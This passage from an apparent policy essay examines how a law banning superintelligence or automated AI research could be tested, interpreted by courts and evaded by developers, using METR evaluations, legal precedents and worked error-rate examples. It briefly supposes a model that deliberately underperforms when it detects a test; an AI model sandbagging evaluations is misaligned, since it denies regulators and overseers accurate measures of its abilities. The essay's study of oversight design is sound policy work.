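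Suppose a government commissions 20 week-long tasks in each of 100 occupations and pays one practitioner $100 an hour to complete each task. The 2,000 tasks would take 80,000 hours and cost $8 million. Having three people do each task, to show how much their times vary, would raise the cost to $24 million before any grading. A government can afford that, although it would have to replace many tasks every year. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points across the whole set but 22 for any single occupation. The test would therefore suit a law that averages success over all the work much better than one that counts the occupations in which a system succeeds.

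Making the tests realistic is harder. As Witkin points out, METR acknowledges that its original tasks differ from ordinary jobs. A program scores them automatically, no other agents take part, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have consequences. An agency could hire people to play clients who change their minds, and hire judges to grade the results, but the tests would be slower and the grades would be disputed more often.

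A public agency or a contractor could run such a test. It would need the finished model before release, the developer's best scaffolds, and a version that doesn't refuse tasks for safety reasons. OpenAI gave METR such a version for the Sol evaluation, along with the model's raw reasoning. The tester would also have to run the model on computers the developer can't monitor, or each test would reveal the secret tasks.

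It should also keep a copy of the model. When METR moved to its current suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026). In a criminal case, the defence might want to repeat the test with different rules, which would be impossible if the authorities had already destroyed the illegal system.

### Testing for AI research automation

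For a trigger on AI research automation, the developer holds most of the evidence. Measuring the share of work that AI does requires records of staff time and of what the agents did. Measuring AI's effect on the speed of research requires those records, data on how much compute went into experiments and training, and an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI. That estimate can't be checked by observation, because a company like Anthropic, which used its own models in 2025, has no record of the same year without them.

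According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), assessing one company, Anthropic, took METR the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. That is about half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Even with that access, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

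Access still changed what METR could conclude. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. An inspector with only the public text would have had no reason to think the company was so close to 2.

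In the November update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. If a laboratory's work were split equally among these three, the average would be 46 per cent. If 70 per cent of it were monitoring and the rest were split evenly, the average would be 64 per cent. An inspector would need the company's task records to know the actual mixture.

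Surveys are a poor substitute for the missing comparison. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Anthropic's staff had put their gain at about 12 times. The companies and their models differ, but probably not by enough to explain a sevenfold gap. A regulator could get better evidence by having a company randomly assign similar tasks to staff with and without AI, although this would measure speed on single tasks and not the whole laboratory's progress.

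Outsiders can test some research ability without companies' internal data. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each one per cent gain in speed took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models, each given up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5 per cent. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and one contest can't represent the work of a frontier laboratory, where researchers also have to choose the problem. But an agency could run dozens of such contests at modest cost and use the results to decide which companies to inspect.

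Inspection can't depend on the laboratories' goodwill. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI didn't use this right to change any conclusions, but METR advises readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. A statutory inspector would need the power to demand records, question staff and give unredacted findings to the regulator. Anthropic's worry that the details would help its rivals justifies withholding them from the public, but not from the inspector. OpenAI already supports one part of this, a legal duty on laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

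Banning the practice of automated AI research would require less of this evidence than banning the capacity for it. If the law names the decisions that people must make, an inspector can check approval records and computer logs while the work is under way, before the next model exists, without estimating how fast the company would have gone without AI. The logs may be incomplete or false.

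## Could a court apply the words, and could a developer get round them?

Even if both sides at a trial accept every log and test score, the court still has to decide whether those facts amount to "automating" AI research. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition can show when a model has reached superintelligence. Courts apply words like "reasonable" without a scientific definition, so the lack of one doesn't alone make a ban unworkable. The wording becomes a problem when honest readers would disagree about many real systems and someone who guesses wrong can go to prison.

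### Six phrases and the systems that divide readers

**"Automate"** can be read broadly or narrowly. Suppose a program takes a researcher's list of 50 experiments, runs them overnight, restarts any that crash and tabulates the results. On the broad reading, it automates AI research in the way a washing machine automates laundry, although someone still has to sort, load and fold the clothes. On the narrow reading, it doesn't, because the verb's object in S. 5493 is "the process of artificial intelligence research and development" and the program handles only one stage of that process. The broad reading would extend the ban to simple software for trying out training settings, which laboratories have used for years, while the narrow reading would cover no known system.

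**"Greatly accelerate"** could refer to a single task or a whole project. If a search tool finds the relevant papers for a project in ten minutes instead of three working days, it speeds up that task more than a hundredfold, but a 100-day project still takes 97 days. The words "the process" favour measuring the whole project. Another article in Reason criticises a similar phrase in Josh Hawley's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require companies to report job changes "substantially due to" replacement or automation by AI. A company that misread that phrase would file a wrong number with the Labor Department.

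Two readers could disagree about whether **"could lead to"** covers a spam filter that retrains itself every night on the day's mail. The filter modifies its own functions, which is one of the six listed traits, but few engineers would expect it to become superintelligent. However, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage, and someone impressed by that result could argue that learning from experience is exactly what today's models lack. The readers disagree because one is judging the filter and the other is judging the trait. They may also disagree about how likely an outcome has to be before it "could" happen.

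Whether a system exceeds people in **"most domains"** depends on how the domains are divided. A medical system might outperform doctors in all 40 specialties and be poor at everything else. If the official list has ten broad fields, the system exceeds people in one. If the list splits medicine into its 40 specialties and leaves the other nine fields whole, the system exceeds people in 40 of 49 and counts as superintelligence. Nobody would deliberately write so lopsided a list, but where to split fields is always partly arbitrary.

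**"Match or exceed."** Two hostile outlets described the sponsors' announcement of 3 September differently. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) said the bill would outlaw any AI "equal to or exceeding human capabilities", and that this could in theory include the software in ordinary computers and smartphones. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* described a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence". In raising smartphones, Townhall ignores the requirement that a system perform well across a broad range of domains. A harder example is a system that writes legal memos as good as a competent lawyer's 49 times out of 50, but cites an invented case in the fiftieth. It matches the lawyer on average, but a client who would sack a lawyer for inventing a case would say that it falls short.

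The 3 September summary and S. 2938 both use the phrase **"can easily be modified to exhibit."** How easy a modification is depends on who makes it. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse AI research tasks. An engineer with the weights might undo that training in a weekend for $500, while a customer using the model through a website couldn't undo it at all.

American courts have applied a similar phrase in federal gun law, which defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court held that some kits of parts qualify, noting that a person new to one kit had built a gun from it in 21 minutes. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), an appeals court accepted that a machine gun could be "readily" restored even though the work took about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. An AI statute could tell courts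 to consider time, cost, skill and equipment, as judges do with guns. It could also set a threshold, such as one per cent of the original training cost.

### What fair notice requires

Under the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment, a federal criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide for themselves. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay the "current rate" of wages in the locality, because employers could only guess what that was. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to produce "credible and reliable" identification, since each officer could decide what was credible.

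*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the closest precedent for "could lead to". A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as burglary, and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court found this hopelessly vague, but said that laws are generally valid if they require a jury to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did.

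S. 5493 may be on the wrong side of that distinction. Its definition covers a characteristic that could lead to superintelligence, so a judge might have to imagine how AI would ordinarily develop from there. Juries apply the law on reckless driving without much difficulty, and a clause would be more like that law if the test were whether a particular system, with the tools its developer gave it, created a substantial risk.

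Courts usually give businesses less protection against vague laws. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation can be less precise because companies can study the law beforehand and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. It added that criminal penalties call for more precision, and that requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind can make up for some vagueness. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge the law for being vague as applied to others. A laboratory that runs 10,000 agents to design its next model would therefore probably lose a vagueness challenge, while a bank that holds a copy of a general-purpose model would have a better chance.

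*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* answers another writer's question about why fuzzy definitions of AGI should matter when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Justice Holmes made much the same point as that writer in *Nash v. United States* (1913), when the Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law. The essay argues that society can survive a court that confuses manslaughter with murder, but might not survive one that permits a dangerous AI.

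A vague ban could let through a system it was meant to stop, even if no court struck the ban down. When a criminal law has two plausible readings, judges may choose the one that favours the defendant, under the rule of lenity. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had been convicted of transporting a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The law covered stolen motor vehicles, including any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because "vehicle" in everyday speech means something that travels on land. A court that read "automate" as narrowly would require a system to do the whole process of AI research. For a system that did less, the research trait would then depend on "greatly accelerate", the vaguer of its two verbs.

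### The critique in Reason, and the problem of recklessness

Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalise today's AI, and also objects to the undefined term "recursive self-improvement" and the penalties for recklessness. In their release of 23 September, the sponsors wrote that existing models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research. Both abilities are on the list of precursors, so if the sponsors' description is right, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories are developing now.

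The missing definition matters less than it seems, because the offence depends on the trait and not on the term. It would matter a great deal in a bill that consisted only of the words "ban RSI". The release is also weaker evidence in court than in a magazine, since judges interpret the text that Congress enacts and give a sponsor's publicity little weight. The sponsors might also accept the conclusion. They want to halt frontier development, so they may have intended to make today's frontier systems illegal.

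That reply is harder to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. If a model has a banned trait, a hospital that holds a copy to draft discharge letters possesses an illegal system. Schlangen's objection is therefore strongest against the ban on possession. A legislature could answer much of the objection by applying the research trait only to people who develop AI or use a system to develop it.

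The *Model Penal Code*, which many states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The sponsors' release might help a prosecutor prove recklessness. A hospital's technology manager who had read that today's models can automate AI research, and kept the model anyway, would have known of a risk. No sensible prosecutor would charge her, but she would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion, and the Court objected to that kind of reliance in *Kolender*.

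"Unjustifiable" causes a different problem, because a developer could defend the risk by pointing to expected benefits. A surgeon who performs an operation with a 30 per cent chance of killing the patient isn't reckless if the patient would certainly die without it. The developer could likewise call witnesses to testify that the medical discoveries it expected justified a 5 per cent risk of producing a banned system. The prosecution would call witnesses on human extinction, and the jury would debate M, W and p, which the legislature had passed the law to settle. The statute should say that expected benefits are no defence.

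State-of-mind requirements also usually concern facts, not the meaning of the law. Suppose a developer knows what its model can do, but its lawyers have advised that "automate" means automating the whole process. If the court disagrees, the developer has made a mistake of law, which is seldom a defence. A recklessness standard therefore does not usually protect a developer from ambiguity in the wording.

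Export control law handles this differently. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* says that supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence in America regardless of intent. That is true for civil fines, but to send someone to prison, prosecutors have to prove a wilful violation, which roughly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as in S. 5493.

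The argument for punishing recklessness is that a rule against only deliberate violations would reward companies for not testing their models. Courts treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed the fact was highly probable. A better compromise is to punish reckless breaches of specific duties. For example, a manager who continues training past a required checkpoint test without checking whether anyone ran it has ignored an obvious risk that it was skipped, and nobody needs to argue about what "test" means.

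### Regulations and rulings in advance

The sponsors also answer complaints about vagueness by saying that the new department could fill in the details when it writes its safety rules. It could, for example, define "automate" as completing 80 per cent of the tasks on a published list, from a one-page instruction and without human correction.

Congress can give an agency that kind of power even when violators can be sent to prison. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the attorney general to add drugs to the banned list temporarily, because Congress had set the criteria. But the bill should grant the power explicitly. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is ambiguous.

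Advance rulings would help individual developers. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned transaction to the Justice Department and get an answer within 30 days. A favourable answer creates a presumption that the transaction is legal, which prosecutors can try to rebut. A laboratory could similarly file its training plan, its forecast of the model's abilities and the names of the people who would make each important decision.

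Whether to decide cases one at a time or write a general rule depends partly on how many people need an answer. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains that precise rules take more work to write and loose standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth the effort when the same question comes up often. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a department could examine each plan. But thousands of hospitals and banks need to know whether they may keep a model, and a public list of lawful models would take much less work than ruling on each case.

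Blaze Media warns that a cabinet-level agency with power over which systems may proceed would invite politicised decisions. A secretary could punish a company that the president disliked. Under a president who opposes limits on AI, as Trump does, a secretary could also declare nearly everything lawful. Publishing the rulings with trade secrets removed, and letting outsiders challenge them in court, would reduce both risks. A ruling should also lapse if the company left out an important fact or later gave the model a much better scaffold.

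### Five ways round a ban

A developer may be able to arrange its work so that a trigger doesn't apply, even when everyone agrees on what the trigger's words mean. The table shows which triggers each method of avoidance defeats if the drafter has taken no precautions.

| Method | Compute limit | Capacity to automate AI research | Practice of automated AI research | Capacity for most professional work |
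|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the work among several models | Defeated if each model counts separately | Defeated if testers examine each model alone | Not defeated | Defeated if testers examine each model alone |
| Keep a person who only approves | Not defeated | Not defeated | Defeated | Not defeated |
| Move the work abroad | Defeated | Defeated until the model returns | Defeated | Defeated until the model returns |
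| Remove a skill that someone can restore | Not defeated | Defeated | Not defeated | Defeated only if the developer removes many skills |
| Keep the system internal | Defeated if the law covers only release | Defeated if the law covers only release | Defeated if the law covers only release | Defeated if the law covers only release |

A developer could try to get round the ban by dividing AI research among several models. One model might propose experiments, a second write the code and a third interpret the results. None of them could do AI research alone, but together they could, using a program that passes work between them. Splitting also works against a compute limit of 10^26 operations, because four models trained with 4 × 10^25 each stay below it although they used 1.6 × 10^26 in total. Banking law addresses a similar trick. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and it is a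 crime to divide a deposit to avoid the report. An AI statute could define a "system" as all the models and software that a developer runs together. The definition should exclude the staff, because otherwise every AI laboratory would already count as a system that does AI research. A good test is what the models and software can accomplish without the staff.

**Nominal approval.** In an earlier example, AI agents propose 500 experiments a day and one employee approves them all, which leaves just under a minute for each in an eight-hour day. A law could limit how many important decisions one person may approve and require written reasons, but AI can write those reasons. Inspectors could learn more by slipping a few plainly dangerous proposals into the queue and seeing whether the employee rejects them.

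**Moving abroad.** Courts presume that Congress legislates only for American territory unless a statute clearly says otherwise, as the Supreme Court explained in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A ban should therefore say that it covers American citizens and companies wherever they work. S. 5493's ban on funding would also help, because it could apply to investors in the United States. But a ban on the practice of automated research would still let a foreign subsidiary have AI design a model and then send the weights to California, where the finished model would be legal. The Tariff Act of 1930 bars imports made with forced labour even when the goods themselves are harmless, and an AI law could similarly bar models built by a forbidden method. However, customs officers can't inspect a file as they would a container.

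None of this would bind a foreign company with no American staff, money or customers. Raus argues that China would ignore such a ban while American companies fell behind. The strength of that objection depends on whether the sponsors can get the international agreements they want, and the wording of a domestic law can't resolve it.

A developer could try to avoid the ban by making its model bad at designing AI experiments while keeping the data needed to reverse the change. The words "can easily be modified" are meant to cover this case, and they work best if the law specifies how much cost or time counts as easy. A ban on automated AI research itself, rather than on models capable of it, doesn't need these words, because the model remains legal until someone restores the skill and sets it to work on AI research.

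A developer could get round some definitions by keeping its model internal. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a company that privately develops a model better than its top researchers at improving AI, and so has a strong incentive to automate its own research. A ban that used S. 2938's definition of deployment, or an AGI definition limited to commercially available systems, would not cover that model. S. 5493 would cover it, but an inspector would still have to discover that it existed.

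### Lessons from guns, drugs, tax and computer exports

The 1994 assault weapons ban shows how easily companies can get round a law by removing listed features. The law banned some guns by name, and any semiautomatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a conspicuous pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor or a barrel threaded for one, and a grenade launcher. Manufacturers kept the pistol grip, removed the bayonet mount and flash suppressor, and sold nearly the same rifle. S. 2938's definition of superintelligence has the same weakness because a system must have all three listed characteristics to qualify. A developer could add a timer that stops the system every four hours and claim that it no longer operates autonomously for long periods. S. 5493's list is harder to escape this way because one trait is enough.

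Christopher Koper's 2004 evaluation for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, found that criminals had used the banned guns in only a small share of gun crimes even before the law. He considered the limit on large magazines more important, because magazine size affects how many shots a person can fire. AI drafters should likewise choose traits that make a system dangerous, rather than traits that merely tend to accompany danger. The 1994 law also let people keep the guns and magazines they already owned. Unlike a rifle, an exempted AI model can be copied a million times and given a better scaffold, so any exemption for existing AI would need to limit both copying and scaffold upgrades.

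Broad wording meant to catch near-copies can also be struck down. Columbus, Ohio, banned dozens of named guns, along with other models by the same makers that had "slight modifications or enhancements". In *Springfield Armory v. City of Columbus* (1994), an appeals court held that this wording was too vague, partly because ordinary buyers couldn't know how a gun's design had developed.

Congress took the same approach to drugs with more success. Chemists had been altering banned drugs slightly to make legal ones, so in 1986 Congress extended the ban to substances intended for human consumption that are "substantially similar" to a banned drug in chemical structure and have a similar or stronger effect. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), chemists disagreed over whether a substance was similar enough, and a federal judge held the law too vague to apply to it. Most courts have upheld the law.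 In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required proof that defendants knew either that the law controlled their substance or which features made it an analogue, and said this requirement eased worries about vagueness.

An AI clause of this kind could ban systems substantially similar to one the department had already listed. It would help against a developer that renamed or slightly changed a banned model. But two models with nearly the same structure can have very different abilities, so the comparison would have to rely mainly on test results, and the knowledge requirement from *McFadden* would be essential.

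Tax law counters avoidance by looking at purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer set up a company for less than a week solely to turn a dividend into a lightly taxed capital gain. She followed the words of the statute, but the Supreme Court ignored the company and let the government collect the tax. Since 2013, Britain's general anti-abuse rule has let the tax authority, after an independent panel has given its opinion, cancel the tax advantage from arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

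S. 5493 would also punish attempts to "circumvent" its prohibitions, according to the release in the Orlando Advocate. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a prosecutor might call a run of 9.9 × 10^25 circumvention, while the developer would call it compliance. Dan Kahan, in *Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse—but Only for the Virtuous* (1997), argues that some uncertainty about criminal law is useful because it discourages people from looking for loopholes. But tax rules against avoidance mostly lead to a larger bill, and a person who guesses wrong doesn't usually go to prison. An AI law could similarly let the regulator stop an abusive project or withdraw a licence, and keep prison for breaches of the precise rules.

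Export controls on computers show that precise rules need repeated revision as technology improves. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell a computer to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia if it could perform more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the government had raised the threshold to 190 billion, because ordinary machines kept exceeding it. Congress slowed the increases in 1997 by requiring a six-month wait before each one took effect, and later cut the wait to 60 days. Raising the threshold kept the rule from covering harmless computers, but a compute limit on AI training has to be lowered over time, because better methods make the same number of operations more dangerous.

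The export rules for AI chips had a different weakness. In October 2022 the government restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 for China. It had the same processing power as Nvidia's A100, but its connection speed was 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia could legally export the chip to China until the government dropped the connection test a year later.

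Joining the tests with "or" would have prevented that, but then the most outdated test can trigger the ban by itself. In a comment on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a campaigner described a proposal to ban training any model with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 training operations, or an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in March 2023. The third test alone would therefore ban training a model as good as one the public has used for more than three years, even if the training took few operations.

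## Two sample clauses applied to the same systems

Checking the exam threshold against GPT-4 would have immediately revealed the campaigner's drafting error. Drafters can test any clause by applying it to a range of systems before a court has to.

The two clauses below are illustrations and do not come from a bill. Both omit some of the protections discussed earlier, which makes it easier to see how much each protection matters.

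**Clause A: AI research automation**

> No person may develop or operate an AI model whose use in a laboratory's AI research makes the laboratory's models improve, over any six months, at least three times as fast as they did on average in 2024 and 2025. Improvement means points gained on the regulator's index, less any gain from additional staff or computing power.

**Clause B: medium-duration cognitive work**

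> No person may develop or operate an AI model that succeeds, without human correction, in at least half of its attempts at tasks making up at least 60 per cent of the listed work. The listed work consists of tasks that accountants, actuaries, architects, civil engineers, financial analysts, graphic designers, lawyers, market researchers, software developers and technical writers did at a computer in 2025, and that take a competent practitioner between one and fifteen working days. Each occupation counts equally, and tasks within an occupation count in proportion to the hours they take.

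Clause A measures the speed-up, regardless of how much of the research AI does. It sets the multiple at three because a multiple of two would put Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold. A laboratory founded in 2026 has no average for the two earlier years, so the regulator would have to assign it an industry figure. Clause B applies its success rate to each task separately, so a model would need perhaps ten attempts at each one. A real list would need many more than ten occupations.

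### Seven systems under both clauses

The figures in the table are invented except 1.7, which is roughly the speed-up that METR's evidence implies for AI's whole contribution at Anthropic in October 2026.

| System | Research speed-up | Share of listed work | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial coding assistant | 1.4 | 7% | Legal | Legal |
| Tool that tunes model settings automatically | 1.05 at a leading laboratory, 4 at a small one | 0% | Banned | Legal |
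| Leading general agent on sale | 1.7 | 62% | Legal | Banned |
| Internal research agent, poor at all else | 4 | 8% | Banned | Legal |
| Forty modest models joined by a scaffold | 3.5 together, at most 1.2 alone | 70% together, at most 15% alone | Legal | Legal |
| Protein model far above human skill | 1 | 0% | Legal | Legal |
| Open-weight model that a third party later improves | 1.6, then 3.3 | 40%, then 65% | Legal, then banned | Legal, then banned |

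Both clauses rightly permit the coding assistant. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a research project and the assistant makes it four times faster, the project runs 1.4 times as fast. Software is a tenth of Clause B's list, so even a perfect coding assistant would score only 10 per cent. But if a laboratory using the assistant with other AI tools worked at 3.2 times its old pace, and at only 2.2 times without the assistant, a prosecutor could argue that the assistant makes the laboratory three times as fast. One fix would be to count only each tool's own contribution, but then four tools that each gave a speed-up of 1.35 times would together give 3.3 times, and all four would be legal. A better fix is to address the clause to the laboratory: "No laboratory may use AI models, singly or together, in a way that makes its models improve…" This would protect the assistant's maker, but it would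 also let anyone lawfully hold a model able to start a feedback loop.

Clause A wrongly catches the tuning tool because it applies to "a laboratory", which includes even the smallest. A small firm whose only research is adjusting a speech-recognition model might well improve that model four times as fast with the tool, and that alone would make the tool illegal for everyone. Limiting the clause to laboratories that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations would prevent this. But it would also exempt small laboratories with much better methods, which will become more common as training gets cheaper.

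The general agent on sale is a harder case. With 20 test tasks for each occupation, Clause B's margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a measured 62 per cent could mean anything from 55 to 69. About 2,400 tasks would reduce the margin to 2 points. Even with a perfect test, the clause would ban one of the most useful products on the market, and whether that is a mistake depends on how likely such an agent is to be dangerous. Raising the required share to 80 per cent would keep the agent legal but would also delay the ban for every other system.

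Clause B misses the internal research agent, which is a serious failure if research automation comes first. A drafter could extend the clause to any model that succeeds at tasks making up 80 per cent of an AI researcher's work. The regulator would then need realistic research tasks, which the laboratories hold. The extension would probably also cover general agents that customers buy for other purposes.

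Clause A applies to the research agent, but late. At four times the old pace, a laboratory makes two years' worth of progress in the six months before the offence is complete. A shorter measurement period would detect a speed-up sooner but less reliably, because progress comes in jumps. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model worth 4 points every four months, and so gains 12 points a year, just as it did in the baseline years. In a month that includes a new model, it gains 4 points instead of the average 1, so it appears to be going four times as fast although its pace hasn't changed. The highest possible reading falls to twice the usual pace over two months, and to a third above the usual pace over six. But a laboratory with a true speed-up of 1.7 would still show 3.4 over a two-month period that happened to include a new model. If the law uses a short period, a high reading should lead to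 an inspection, and a conviction should require a high reading over the longer period.

Neither clause covers the forty joined models, because each refers to "an AI model". Both would cover them if they referred instead to "any models and software that a person runs together", but this would burden customers. A consultancy that connects twelve licensed programs could combine them in 4,083 ways, counting every group of two or more, and no maker will have tested them all. The clause could apply the wider definition only to people who run more than, say, 1,000 copies at once. This would exempt most customers, but also anyone who arranged 900 copies efficiently enough to reach the banned capability.

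The protein model is legal under both clauses although it outperforms every biologist. That is the right result for a tool that helps design medicines. If it could also help design a deadlier virus, leaving it legal would be a serious omission. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help, because the model's scores are close to zero, so the law would need a separate clause on weapons. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the British draft, includes one on the capability "to independently design, produce, modify or procure" dangerous technologies, including chemical and biological weapons. A model has that capability independently only if people contribute no meaningful direction, so a protein model that suggests sequences to a trained biologist would still be legal. Deleting "independently" would extend the clause to that model, but also to a good deal of ordinary drug-design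 software.

The open-weight model is legal on the day its developer publishes it. A year later, a small company spends $300,000 on retraining and a better scaffold, and the result falls under both clauses. The company has committed an offence, but if it has published the new weights, convicting it won't get them back. Suppose both clauses also covered any model that someone could modify, for less than one per cent of its original training cost, so that it qualified. If the original model cost $40 million to train, its first release would have been illegal. However, the developer would have had to foresee methods that nobody had yet invented, and a cautious developer would stop publishing weights that were harmless.

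The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft for the US House, leaves this gap. It puts safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes later fine-tuning by "the developer of such model". If one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold, but a defence lawyer could argue that neither company has trained a covered model. The second company would probably be exempt anyway, because the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $50 million. An earlier licensing plan from ControlAI covered third parties by requiring a licence from developers who build applications on an approved model. That would work for companies that regulators can locate, but not for anonymous users who had downloaded the weights.

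### When either trigger is enough, and when a law needs both

Before any repairs to the clauses, a law that applied when a system met either one would ban the tuning tool, the general agent, the research agent and the improved open-weight model. A law that required both would ban only the improved open-weight model. It would allow the research agent, which many supporters of a ban find the most worrying of the seven systems.

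Suppose each test misses 20 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly catches 10 per cent of ordinary ones, and the errors are independent. If meeting either test triggers the ban, the law misses only the dangerous systems that both tests miss, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, but it wrongly catches 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent of ordinary ones. If a system must meet both tests, the law misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent of dangerous systems but wrongly catches only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

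The better rule depends on how the harm of leaving a dangerous system legal (M) compares with the harm of banning a harmless one (W). In a market with 10 dangerous systems and 1,000 harmless ones, "either" misses 0.4 dangerous systems on average and bans 190 harmless ones, while "both" misses 3.6 and bans 10. If M is 100 times W, the total harm is 230 W under "either" and 370 W under "both". If M is only 10 times W, the totals are 194 W and 46 W. The totals are equal when M is about 56 times W. The total from using one test alone is always exactly halfway between the other two, so that option is never the least harmful of the three.

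Errors in real tests aren't independent, because they share causes. Programming skill raises a system's score on both clauses. If testers use a poor scaffold, a model will look weaker at both research and accountancy, and a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test will probably do so in both. Suppose that when one test misses a dangerous system, the other misses it 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, and that when one wrongly catches an ordinary system, the other also catches it half the time.

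| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Wrongly caught, independent errors | Missed, shared errors | Wrongly caught, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Either is enough | 4% | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| Both required | 36% | 1% | 28% | 5% |

When tests share errors, every combination of them behaves more like a single test. With M at 100 times W, the advantage of "either" over "both" falls from 140 W to 60 W. A second test therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. An inspection of laboratory records and a test on paid professional tasks are a better pair than two sets of programming problems. One test can even tend to catch the systems that the other misses. Clause B misses a narrow research agent because the agent is narrow, but that narrowness has no effect on Clause A. If no dangerous system escaped both tests, "either" would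 miss none.

A law can also attach different consequences to meeting one clause and meeting both. If meeting one pauses further development and meeting both leads to a ban, then, with independent errors, the law bans 64 per cent of dangerous systems, pauses 32 per cent and misses 4 per cent. It bans 1 per cent of ordinary systems and pauses 18 per cent. If a pause is a tenth as burdensome as a ban, the burden on ordinary systems is equivalent to banning 2.8 per cent of them, compared with 19 per cent under the plain "either" rule. A pause protects people only if it gives the regulator time for a better test. It also has to cover internal use, or the research agent will go on working throughout.

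S. 5493 also has a pause and a ban, but it doesn't link them this way. Its pause ends when the new department has written its rules, regardless of what tests of the paused systems have shown.

### Compute as a first screen

Testing every model would be expensive and mostly pointless, so a regulator can use a compute threshold to choose which ones to test. Suppose 95 per cent of dangerous systems and 2 per cent of ordinary ones exceed the threshold, and the regulator then applies one test with the same error rates as before. It tests only 20 of 1,000 ordinary systems and wrongly bans two. It misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of dangerous systems, only 4 percentage points more than if it had tested everything.

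That is a good trade-off while the screen is new. If better training methods let 40 per cent of dangerous systems stay below the threshold, the law would miss 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52 per cent of them, and even with a perfect test it would miss 40 per cent. This could happen suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold. A reduction of that size would mean that a model that used to need 10^26 operations would need only 1.4 × 10^25.

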